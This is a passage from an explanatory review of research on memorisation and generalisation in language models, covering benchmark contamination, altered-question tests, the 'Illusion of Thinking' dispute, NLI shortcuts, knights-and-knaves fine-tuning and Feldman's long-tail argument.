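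| **What follows about generalisation** | Very little, since a model can recite a solution and also understand it | A high score can mean a stored answer or a learned method | Success on altered versions is evidence of generalisation; failure can have several causes |

Repetition pushes extraction and the leave-out score in opposite directions, which is why Zhang and colleagues found lower scores for documents with more near-duplicates.

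### Reciting a text and depending on its wording

A model may be able to recite a text or depend on its familiar wording, and either can happen without the other.

A model that can recite a text may or may not fail when the text is altered. Fascendini and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could recite the same number of riddles, but only Claude failed most of the altered versions. Wei and colleagues found a particularly severe dependence on format when they added WinoGrande questions to models' training data. They wrote some as sentences with the gap filled in and others as multiple-choice questions, then tested each in the other format. The models did worse on these questions than on new ones, and when the training version was multiple-choice, accuracy fell as the number of copies rose. Wei and colleagues did not report whether the models could recite the questions,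 but some had appeared 256 times in training.

A model can also depend on familiar wording without being able to recite it. Qwen3.5 did much worse on the altered riddles although it could recite hardly any of the originals. A model may also have memorised a method instead of a text, like the models in *MATH-Perturb* that applied a familiar technique to altered problems where it no longer worked.

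In the remaining combination, a model neither recites a text nor depends on its wording, but it may still have memorised the facts, as another *Hubble* experiment shows. Wei and colleagues trained models on many different rewordings of invented biographies, so that the models had no fixed text to recite. The models could still supply personal details in response to new kinds of prompt. At high numbers of copies, the larger model supplied these details from a name alone more accurately than a model trained on exact copies. It had memorised the facts independently of their wording, so testing for exact recitation or paraphrasing the prompt could easily miss the memory. However, after training on rewordings of a question from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the model still failed to answer the original.

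### Detecting leaked benchmark questions

Extraction is most useful here for showing that a model has seen a benchmark. In 2025, it helped explain a strange result in reinforcement learning. Several studies had found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models improved at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, considered two explanations. Qwen might have stored the test questions and answers, so that almost any further training would bring them out. Or it might be so good at mathematics that even useless rewards helped. They gave each model the first 60% of the text of each problem and counted how often it supplied the rest exactly:

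| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two comparisons make the evidence of exposure strong. Llama could complete few of the same MATH-500 problems, so their wording is not easy to guess. Qwen could complete none of the problems from the two newest benchmarks, so its success on MATH-500 isn't explained by a general skill at guessing how mathematics problems end.

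One MATH-500 problem is to find how many whole numbers *n* greater than 1 make 2<sup>24</sup> a perfect *n*th power. Qwen2.5-7B was given the first 40% of the text, which doesn't include 2<sup>24</sup>, and produced the rest of the question, a full solution and the correct answer, 7.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given only 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reasonably treat such answers as a sign of contamination, but the model may not have memorised the answers. It filled in the missing text for about as many problems as it answered correctly, so it could have recalled the rest of each question and then solved it.

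#### Random rewards on fresh problems

The researchers then wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps, which no model could have stored. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards steadily improved its results, while random rewards brought no reliable gain. When they inverted the rewards, so that better answers earned less, performance quickly collapsed. They concluded that contamination, rather than mathematical strength, explained the earlier gains on MATH-500.

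They also propose a mechanism by which random rewards would strengthen whatever the model already considers very likely, such as a memorised answer. The training method limits how far one update can move a token's probability, here to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. If a token already has a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit applies, so random rewards tend to push the token's probability up. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel out.

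The results make it hard to believe that random rewards teach mathematics. They are less conclusive about where the gains on MATH-500 came from, for three reasons:

- The proposed mechanism would also strengthen an answer that the model had worked out with confidence.
- Much of the apparent gain came from learning a format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially did badly when the prompt used a chat layout, and training largely brought it back to the score it already had without that layout.
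- Long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics, and the researchers gave partial credit for close answers on the new problems but not on MATH-500.

Contamination also doesn't mean the model lacked skill. After training with correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B surpassed the best of 16 attempts by its untrained version on the new problems, while Llama did not. Wu, Zhang and colleagues accept that Qwen is probably better at mathematics than Llama.

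### Reconstructing medical exam questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tried a looser test of familiarity on 2,576 medical exam questions. They showed twelve models only the answer options and asked them to reconstruct the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the reconstruction asked the same thing as the original. The best model succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and the weakest on 9.3%.

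All twelve models were more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct:

| | Questions the model could reconstruct | Other questions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With answer options | 88.4% | 81.0% | 7.4 points |
| Without answer options | 62.9% | 48.4% | 14.5 points |

When the options were removed, the models' advantage on questions they could reconstruct grew from 7.4 to 14.5 points, partly because accuracy with the options was already close to its ceiling. In terms of odds, the advantage hardly changed. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.8 times as high for these questions, both with and without the options. The larger gap in points therefore does not by itself show that the models remembered these questions and that memory helped more without the options.

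#### Are easier questions easier to reconstruct?

Reconstruction and accuracy could also be linked without any memory of the questions. If the options are scurvy, rickets, beriberi and pellagra, anyone with medical training can tell that the question is about vitamin deficiencies. A model that knows the subject well is more likely both to guess what the question asks and to answer it correctly.

Nananukul and Kejriwal's checks support this explanation. They had Claude Opus 5.5 inspect 120 of the accepted reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it judged that a model could have inferred 107 of them from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge, and it found no distinctive detail that only memory could have supplied. However, the models had been instructed not to invent details about patients, so such details had little chance to appear.

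The most informative check compares different models on the same question, which removes differences in difficulty between questions. If remembering a question helps, models that can reconstruct it should answer it correctly more often than those that can't. The odds ratio was only 1.07 and not statistically significant (p = 0.43). The 7.4-point advantage therefore seems to come mostly from which questions the models could reconstruct. The most likely reason is that those questions are easier, although the same pattern would appear if every model had seen them many times.

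A test closer to verbatim extraction also found little sign of memorisation. The researchers gave each model the first half of 180 questions and asked for the exact continuation, either naming the dataset or describing the text only as a medical exam question. Average overlap with the true text was almost the same in both conditions (22.4 and 22.3 on a scale of 100). This similarity is weak evidence, because a model that had memorised a question could reproduce it without being given the dataset's name. Better evidence is that only 10 of 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 of 2,160 without it came close to the original wording, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed more than half of MATH-500 exactly.

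## When is a drop in accuracy evidence of memorisation?

Models lost accuracy in most of the experiments described so far, but not always because they had memorised something. Sometimes they did worse because the new numbers were larger, the king was in check, or an odd phrase looked like a misprint. When accuracy falls after a small change to a question, a researcher therefore has to establish several other things before concluding that the model had memorised the original.

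Pleiss and colleagues define memorisation as accurate performance on tasks that resemble the training data, and generalisation as accurate performance on tasks that do not. Under this definition, good play in common chess openings counts as memorisation whether the model has stored the moves or has learned a method that works best on the positions it has practised most.

If memorisation means instead that the model's success depended on the familiar text, the argument rests on six premises:

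- The changed question demands no more skill than the original.
- The changed question is clear, so a careful reader would not take the edit for a misprint.
- The model can solve the same question in an unfamiliar setting.
- The drop is larger than chance would produce.
- The model's errors point back to the original question.
- The drop grows with the model's exposure to the original.

An argument can survive without one or two of these, but each missing premise leaves room for another explanation.

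### Is the changed question harder?

A model that has memorised nothing will also lose accuracy if the changed question is harder, as it was for some models when *GSM-Symbolic* used larger numbers. The best protection against this is an edit that keeps the original method usable and the working about the same length. Tighidet and colleagues raise this problem with earlier work that used invented documents. Some of it compared an invented dataset with a different real one, and some rewrote whole passages, which can move the evidence or change the steps that lead to the answer.

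Researchers can also check whether one version is harder by giving both to people, as Fascendini and colleagues did with riddles. But people and models don't find the same things hard. An extra digit makes a question only slightly harder for a person, but it can change how a model's tokenizer splits the number. Testing a model that has never seen either version is a better check. The comparison with edited unseen questions, which LiMem also requires, is another good one.

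### Could the edit look like a mistake?

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* describes a fault called input distrust, in which the model treats the question as containing a typing or translation error and answers the one the user supposedly meant. This happened even with a question that stated it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a famous puzzle about moving disks between pegs). Changing a question back to its famous version requires knowing that version, but this is a different fault from being unable to solve the new one, and a user who really had made a typing error would welcome the correction.

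The first of the researchers' three controls was to filter the edits. A language model wrote 1,100 variants of 220 competition problems, and the researchers kept only the 84 that were valid and solvable and had different answers. One rejected variant multiplied a number of cards by −3. More than nine in ten of the automatic edits were unsuitable, which is a reason to distrust unfiltered benchmarks.

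The researchers also checked whether a model had taken in the changed condition. A second model judged this from the beginning of the reasoning, and the researchers then calculated accuracy only for the answers that passed. On 80 altered puzzles, the reasoning version of Qwen3-32B took in the conditions in 96% of its answers but got only 38% of those right, so misreading explains few of its errors. However, the check needs visible reasoning. Only 40% of o4-mini's answers passed, perhaps because OpenAI hides most of that model's reasoning.

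A model can also detect a condition but treat it as a mistake. To test for this, the researchers added hints, including a statement that the problem contained no typing errors. Without a hint, Qwen3-32B solved 73% of the original problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 30% of the altered ones. Three hints reduced this 43-point gap to between 33 and 36 points. Treating conditions as mistakes may therefore account for up to a quarter of the gap, though the margins of error are wide. The rest doesn't measure memorisation either, because the altered problems required a different solution.

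### Can the model solve it in another setting?

Suppose a model answers 57 to the train problem with 84 passengers but fails when the train leaves with 96. If it can do the same sum about 96 books on a shelf, the familiar text probably caused the error. If it fails again, it probably can't do the sum, so we have no reason to attribute the error to the familiar text. But the earlier answer of 57 then looks more like recall, provided that the sums with 84 and 96 are equally hard.

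The control thus separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that a model succeeded on the original because it had stored the answer. The small models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained on copies of MATH support this claim, because they could solve almost nothing without the copies. The second is that familiar wording misled a model that had the necessary skill. The better scores on unpuzzles moved to a new setting support this second claim.

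Without this control, ordinary weakness can be mistaken for memorisation. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* also tested models on computer-generated tasks with no famous original. In one task, a model had to say which of four sets of true and false values made a logical formula true. For one group of formulas, OpenAI's o1 was always right on the simplest ones but right only 35% of the time on the most deeply nested, where guessing would give 25%. The researchers suspect that small errors built up over many steps. A person would find the longer task tedious but no harder to understand, so failing an "easy" question is not in itself a sign of memorisation.

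### Could the drop be chance?

Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 problems only in their original form and 5 only in their edited form. Its accuracy has fallen by 5 points, with a standard error of:

> √(10 + 5 − 5<sup>2</sup>/100) / 100 ≈ 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points

Chance could easily produce such a drop, but with 1,000 problems and the same proportions, the standard error would be 1.2 points and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

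The extra problems have to be new ones, not more variants of the same hundred. Długosz and colleagues connect this to a mistake that the psychologist Herbert Clark described in 1973, the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Psychologists had tested people on a few words and drawn conclusions about language in general, without allowing for the choice of words. Researchers can easily make the same mistake with results on 100 school problems.

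The choice of statistical method also affects which changes in accuracy count as significant. Długosz and colleagues first used a simpler calculation of uncertainty and found significant changes in two more models, one of them because of a faulty fit. Mirzadeh and colleagues do not think that extensive statistical testing adds much to their main argument. That is reasonable for their largest losses, such as the 32 points GPT-4o lost when they added an irrelevant clause, but not for the losses of a few points that followed new names and numbers.

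### Do the errors match the original?

Direct recall can't be the main cause of the errors if few of them repeat the original problem's answer or steps, as in *MemoReason*. Even if many do, the researcher still has to rule out chance and careless reading.

*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scores each token in a model's reasoning for several possible sources of memorisation. For up to 67% of the wrong tokens, the highest score went to local memorisation, in which the few tokens just before make the next one likely. One source has to score highest for every token, so this doesn't mean that memorisation caused 67% of the errors. Continuing a habitual phrase, as in local memorisation, is also different from recalling a stored question.

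Counting errors can understate how much a model recalls, as well as overstate it, because recall does not always lead to a wrong answer. When eight models answered the 97 unpuzzles, between 2 and 13 of each model's correct answers included material from the original puzzle.

### Does the effect grow with exposure?

The most direct evidence of memorisation is a drop in accuracy that grows with the number of times a model has seen the original. Harder numbers, odd wording or chance could also cause a drop, but there is no reason to expect that drop to grow with exposure. In the strongest design, researchers set the number of copies of the original before training, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with MATH and Wei and colleagues did in *Hubble*.

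For a finished model, researchers have to estimate exposure from signs such as how much of a question the model can recite, how many copies are online, or when the question first appeared. These signs are weaker evidence because common questions may differ from rare ones in other ways, such as being easier. A guess about exposure without any measurement is weaker still, and the best-known dispute about what falling accuracy means includes one such guess.

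### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published a study of reasoning models that received wide press coverage. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, had become wary of mathematics benchmarks. Models did worse on AIME problems from 2025 than on those from 2024, although human contestants did better, which may mean that the older problems had leaked into training data. The researchers therefore used four puzzles whose size they could increase while the rules stayed the same. Two of them became the focus of the dispute:

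- In the **Tower of Hanoi**, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves.
- In **River Crossing**, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

The models' accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi and three pairs in River Crossing. Near that size, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

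In "The Illusion of Thinking", Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about four in River Crossing. The paper suggests that the likely reason is familiarity, since the web has few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles.

#### Impossible puzzles and long answers

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment largely written by the model Claude Opus. According to *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, the comment began as a joke but raised some legitimate concerns. The most serious was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure.

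Lawsen also objected to the length of the answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a full list of moves for 12 or 13 disks uses up the limit of 64,000 tokens. Some models wrote that they would stop early to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the moves, several models gave correct programs for 15 disks.

The second objection is weaker. The collapse began well below 12 disks, as Lawsen acknowledged after correcting an error in an earlier version. The test with programs had few trials, and a model could have recalled the program, since writing one for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise.

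#### The reply from Apple

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues restricted River Crossing to fewer than six pairs and removed the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They argued that their findings still stood. Models failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, models typically made their first error around move 40 of 255, long before they ran out of space. Shojaee and colleagues kept their main claims when the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

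Shojaee and colleagues also addressed the objection that small errors add up over a long list of moves. A model that gets each move right with a probability of 99% will complete the 31 moves for five disks 73% of the time, but the 255 moves for eight disks only 8% of the time, with no change in skill. They tested DeepSeek-R1 without any randomness in its choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. That rules out random choice as the cause, but a model that always picks the most probable token can still make mistakes.

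Their own figures are better evidence that a constant error rate does not explain the whole collapse. A first error around move 40 implies an error rate of roughly 2.5% per move. At that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle less than half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew.

#### A repeat with solvable puzzles

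Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both tests with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. Larger puzzles were not always harder for the model. It reliably solved even a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

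For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time to keep each answer short. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Each result rests on only ten attempts per puzzle size, but together they indicate that Lawsen was right about the impossible puzzles, and that Shojaee and colleagues were right that output limits don't explain the failures at eight disks.

Neither side showed that memorisation caused the collapse. Larger puzzles take more work, so the comparison did not meet the premise that both tasks require equal skill, and nobody measured how many River Crossing solutions were in the models' training data. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the puzzle sizes at which they failed are a poor guide to where current models fail.

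### Does stable accuracy show understanding?

A drop in accuracy doesn't prove memorisation, and stable accuracy after a change may not show that a model has understood the question. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tested this with changes so severe that understanding should have become difficult or impossible.

They used natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The committee approved the budget" contradicts "The committee never approved the budget". Without nouns, these become "The approved the" and "The never approved the". A reader can no longer tell what the sentences are about, but "never" still suggests a contradiction.

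Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compared two benchmarks. MNLI dates from 2018. ANLI dates from 2020, and the people who wrote its hypotheses tried to fool strong models, which leaves fewer such hints. To compare models of different ability, the researchers calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept:

> R = 100 × (accuracy after the change − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

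RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model that they trained for this task, scored 87.8% on MNLI with the nouns and 72.8% without them. Guessing gives 33.3%, so R is 39.5/54.5, or 72%. These are the results without nouns:

| Model | Kept on MNLI | Kept on ANLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoBERTa | 72% | 24% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70% | 19% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 26% |
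| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 | 43% | 38% |

Every model that answered directly kept much more of its accuracy on MNLI. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned first, did not, but it answered only 400 questions per benchmark.

An edit can also lower accuracy partly by shifting a model towards one answer, which has nothing to do with memorisation either. Where possible, the figures are corrected for this. When nouns were removed from the MNLI questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, up from 52%. Its uncorrected accuracy would suggest that it had kept only 22% of its advantage.

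#### Shortcuts and memorised questions

Two explanations could account for the good results on MNLI. The models may have seen the questions in training and recognised them even without nouns. Or they may have used shortcuts, such as treating "never" as a sign of contradiction. The two explanations lead to different predictions:

| Test | If the model memorised the question | If the model uses a shortcut |
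| --- | --- | --- |
| A new question with the same cue | The advantage disappears | The advantage remains |
| A familiar question without the cue | The advantage may remain | The advantage disappears |
| Leaving the question out of training | Performance falls, unless copies remain | Performance hardly changes, because other questions teach the same cue |

#### Exposure did not predict the results

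Talman and Chatzikyriakidis first looked for signs that models had seen MNLI more than ANLI. When they hid a word that appeared nowhere else in the question, Qwen3.8-27B recovered it about as often in MNLI as in ANLI. A search of OLMo's public training data found 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round but only 21% of those from MNLI. If familiar text helped a model cope with missing nouns, accuracy should have fallen less on ANLI.

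Within each benchmark, they also compared questions whose premises appeared in that data with questions whose premises did not. Only 7 of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference, when chance alone would produce about four, and the differences went in both directions. But these checks mostly concern exposure to the source text. The search found very few hypotheses and would have missed reformatted copies of the benchmark, so some models may still have seen complete questions.

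Hints in the hypothesis were a better predictor of the drop in accuracy. A simple program that read only the hypotheses answered 54% of MNLI questions correctly, compared with 42% to 43% on ANLI. When the nouns were removed, OLMo 3 32B's accuracy fell 7.5 points less on the MNLI questions that this program could solve than on the others. When only nouns and verbs were kept, which removed words such as "not" and "never", its accuracy fell more on the questions the program could solve. Qwen3.8-27B and the smaller OLMo 3 showed the same reversal, but the models available only through their providers did not.

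#### Questions that no model had seen

The clearest result came from new questions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 questions from sentences that had appeared on Wikipedia after 1 September 2026, and volunteers checked the questions. The hypothesis imitated MNLI's style in 168 and avoided the best-known hints in 148. The other 52 paired earlier and later versions of Wikipedia sentences.

When nouns were removed, all eight large language models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style questions (50% to 75%) than on those without the hints (37% to 57%). When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept more of it on the questions without the hints. No model could have memorised any of these questions, so the pattern supports Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's preferred explanation of shortcuts in the dataset.

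The size of the effect is less certain. Without nouns, the difference for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was only four percentage points (53% against 49%), and the two kinds of hypothesis also differed in length. Models kept more of their accuracy on the questions without the best-known hints than on ANLI, so other cues may remain, or the new questions may be easier.

A model that uses a shortcut may still understand the question. With the nouns in place, the models solved 93% to 98% of the new questions that avoided the hints. They could draw the inference without the hints, but an MNLI score can't show whether they drew it or relied on the hints.

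Knowledge can also keep accuracy stable. On yes/no questions about biomedical research, five models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage over guessing after the researchers removed all the evidence. The wording of the questions contained few clues to the answers, so the models probably knew many of them already.

### Which studies meet which premise?

The table applies the six premises to the main experiments so far. "Partly" means that the evidence is mixed, indirect or limited to some models. A dash means that the premise doesn't apply, usually because the changed version is in an unfamiliar setting. No study meets all six. The copies of MATH and the riddles, which make the strongest case for memorisation, are among the studies that meet the premise about exposure.

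| Experiment | No more skill | Clear | Solved in a new setting | Beyond chance | Errors point back | Grows with exposure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copies of MATH (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not tested | Yes |
| Riddles (Fascendini and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Unpuzzles (*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*) | Yes | Not tested | Partly | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
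| RoR-Bench (Yan and colleagues) | Not tested | Partly | Not tested | Yes | Partly | Not tested |
| New names and numbers (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | Not tested | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Simple edits to MATH (Huang and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Not tested | Partly | Not tested | Partly |
| GSM1k (Zhang, Da and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | – | Partly | – | Partly |
| Chess positions (Pleiss and colleagues) | Partly | Yes | – | Yes | Not tested | Partly |
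| Invented articles (Tighidet and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No | No |
| Larger puzzles (Shojaee and colleagues) | No | Partly | Not tested | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |

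## Can a model memorise examples and learn the rule at once?

A model can memorise its training examples and learn the rule behind them in the same training run. Xie and colleagues demonstrated this most clearly by fine-tuning two models on puzzles about knights and knaves. As training went on, the models memorised more of the training puzzles and also solved more puzzles they had never seen.

### How the puzzles work

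Knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one two-person puzzle, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says, in effect, that he and Oliver are of the same kind. A solver can go through the possibilities:

1. Suppose Oliver is a knight. His statement is true, so Jacob is a knave. Jacob's claim that they are of the same kind is then false, as a knave's claim must be. This works.
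2. Suppose Oliver is a knave and Jacob is a knight. Jacob's claim would be false, but knights don't lie.
3. Suppose both are knaves. Jacob's claim would be true, but knaves don't tell the truth.

Oliver is therefore a knight and Jacob a knave. In an edited version, Oliver says both are knights. Steps 2 and 3 still rule out Oliver being a knave, so he is telling the truth and both are knights. The edit replaces one word and changes the answer, but the puzzle takes about as much work to solve as before.

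A program generates the puzzles, building each statement at random from simple claims about who is lying, joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if". It then tries every combination of knights and knaves and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one fits. The program can also write out a solution step by step. About 10<sup>24</sup> different eight-person puzzles are possible, so no training set could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

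### Memorisation and accuracy rose together

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open model, and GPT-4o mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI. They trained a separate version for every puzzle size from two to eight people, with 1,000 puzzles per size (200 for two people, because few such puzzles exist). They trained some versions only on questions and final answers, and others on the worked steps as well. Without fine-tuning, the best models of the time other than OpenAI's o1 solved at most 70% of two-person puzzles and 11% of eight-person ones.

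GPT-4o mini solved nearly all of its training puzzles at sizes such as three and five people. LiMem is the share of puzzles that a model solves only in their original form, and on eight-person training puzzles it reached about 50%. Unreliability alone would be expected to produce at most half that if the edited puzzles were equally hard. LiMem was higher when the edit changed the logic than when it changed only the names or the order of the statements.

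Yet accuracy on new puzzles also rose, and the models failed on the edited versions of a shrinking share of the puzzles they had solved. LiMem can rise while this share falls if the model solves many more puzzles overall. Suppose a model at first solves 20 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 4 of them after an edit. Later it solves 90 and still solves 45 of them after an edit. The share it loses has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the number it loses has risen from 16 to 45, so LiMem has risen from 0.16 to 0.45. The model also now solves 45 puzzles in both forms, up from 4.

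### Signs that the models learned a rule

Training on one puzzle size generally improved accuracy on both larger and smaller puzzles. Xie and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with answers but no worked steps. It then solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Random guessing would solve 0.4%. It also solved about 90% of four- and five-person puzzles, although it had trained on neither size. Llama3-8B reached 87% on three-person puzzles after the same kind of training, and stored answers could not produce any of these results.

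The models may still have learned only part of a method. Xie and colleagues ask whether accuracy stayed below 100% because the models had picked up shortcuts that solve only some puzzles. Jacob's statement suggests one possible shortcut. Whenever an islander says "he and I are of the same kind", the other person must be a knight, whatever anyone else says. A model could learn several such patterns and solve many new puzzles without a method that works for all of them.

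The researchers also examined Llama3-8B's internal values after it had trained on answers alone. They gave it puzzles followed by a true or false claim about one islander's role, and fitted a simple classifier to those values. Around the 14th layer, the classifier separated 200 true claims from 200 false ones almost perfectly, but high accuracy is easier to reach when a classifier is tested on the same claims used to fit it, as this one was. The comparison with the original model, where accuracy was usually below 90%, is more informative. Fine-tuning does seem to have made true and false claims easier to tell apart.

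#### Training on wrong answers

In another experiment, Xie and colleagues reversed the role of at least one islander in each training answer. Llama3-8B got better at new puzzles even when every answer it trained on was wrong. GPT-4o mini did not improve after training on five-person puzzles with only wrong answers, and it did worse on easier puzzles. It could still improve when no more than half of the answers were wrong.

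Xie and colleagues suggest that Llama3-8B, when fine-tuned on wrong answers, may have learned from the roles that were still correct, but this is at best part of the explanation. If each number of reversed roles was equally likely, a wrong answer to a five-person puzzle had on average three wrong roles and two right ones. Llama3-8B may also have improved by learning how to present an answer. Before fine-tuning, it solved almost no three-person puzzles in the standard test, although random guessing would solve one in eight. The gains from wrong answers are therefore much weaker evidence of reasoning than the 52% on unseen eight-person puzzles.

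### Telling recalled puzzles from reasoned ones

A model may recall some answers and work out others. To tell them apart, Xie and colleagues labelled each training puzzle that a model had solved as reasoned if the model also solved an edited version, and as memorised if it did not. They then trained classifiers to predict the label, some from the words and length of the puzzle, its worked solution or the model's response, and others from the model's internal values.

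The table gives results for three-person puzzles in which the edit changed one simple claim. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random memorised puzzle above a random reasoned one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Model | Trained on | Classifier used | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | Answers only | Text | 0.629 |
| GPT-4o mini | Worked steps | Text | 0.787 |
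| Llama3-8B | Answers only | Text | 0.627 |
| Llama3-8B | Answers only | Internal values | 0.70 |

The classifiers did better than chance but made many mistakes. Some of these may come from wrong labels, since a model can fail an edited puzzle through random error or solve one by luck.

### Why memorising can be necessary

The puzzles show that memorising need not prevent a model from generalising. Feldman went further and argued that a model sometimes has to memorise in order to generalise well. His argument has four steps:

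1. Real data contain many rare kinds of example. Photographs of birds, for instance, include hundreds of uncommon species and unusual views.
2. A model often cannot classify a rare kind correctly until it has seen at least one example of it.
3. When a kind appears only once in training, the model cannot tell whether it is merely uncommon, and likely to come up again, or so rare that it will hardly ever reappear.
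4. The model therefore has to memorise all such examples, including the useless ones, or lose accuracy on the useful ones.

In an invented example, a model trains on 1,000 photographs of birds. Most show common birds, but 30% show one of the kinds in the table.

| | Uncommon kinds | Extremely rare kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of kinds | 200 | 10,000 |
| Frequency of each kind | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
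| Share of all photographs | 20% | 10% |
| Kinds expected exactly once in training | About 74 | About 99 |
| Share of new photographs showing those kinds | 7.4% | 0.1% |

The model has about 173 photographs that are each the only one of their kind. If it ignores them all, its error rate on new photographs could be up to 7.5 percentage points higher. Nearly all of the benefit of memorising them comes from the 74 that belong to uncommon kinds, but nothing in a single photograph distinguishes these from the other 99.

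The same argument applies to wrong labels. If the only photograph of its kind is mislabelled, the model has no other examples to correct the error, so it does best to memorise the label as long as most labels are right. When many similar examples have correct labels, memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

Feldman also calculated how much the error rate rises when a model fails to fit one-off examples. The calculation used a standard long-tailed distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 items and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. In a task with ten categories, the best possible error rate is about 15%, and a model that failed to fit those examples would have an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

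The argument depends on its second step, that nothing else in the data reveals the right answer. This is plausible for bird species or obscure facts, but one method solves every knights-and-knaves puzzle, so an ideal learner would not need to memorise any of them. Feldman and Zhang suggest that memorisation could also arise less directly, because developers tune their training methods for accuracy on data with many rare cases, and methods tuned this way also memorise examples that are of no use.

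### Removing the memorised examples

If Feldman is right, removing memorised examples from the training data should lower accuracy on new examples. Feldman and Zhang tested this with image classifiers. In ImageNet, about 32% of the training photographs had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new photographs by about 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorised photographs were therefore more useful than average, but not by much.

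In a second, more targeted test on CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang picked out memorised training photographs that each clearly raised accuracy on at least one test photograph. There were at most 1,015, about 2% of the training set. Without them, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of that loss came from the 888 test photographs that the memorised ones had helped with, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. The theory predicts this, since each memorised example should help mainly with the few cases that resemble it.

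Some of this benefit is closer to contamination than to generalisation. CIFAR-100 contains many near-copies, and the strongest influences were almost always between near-copies or photographs from the same series. But these made up less than a fifth of the influences.

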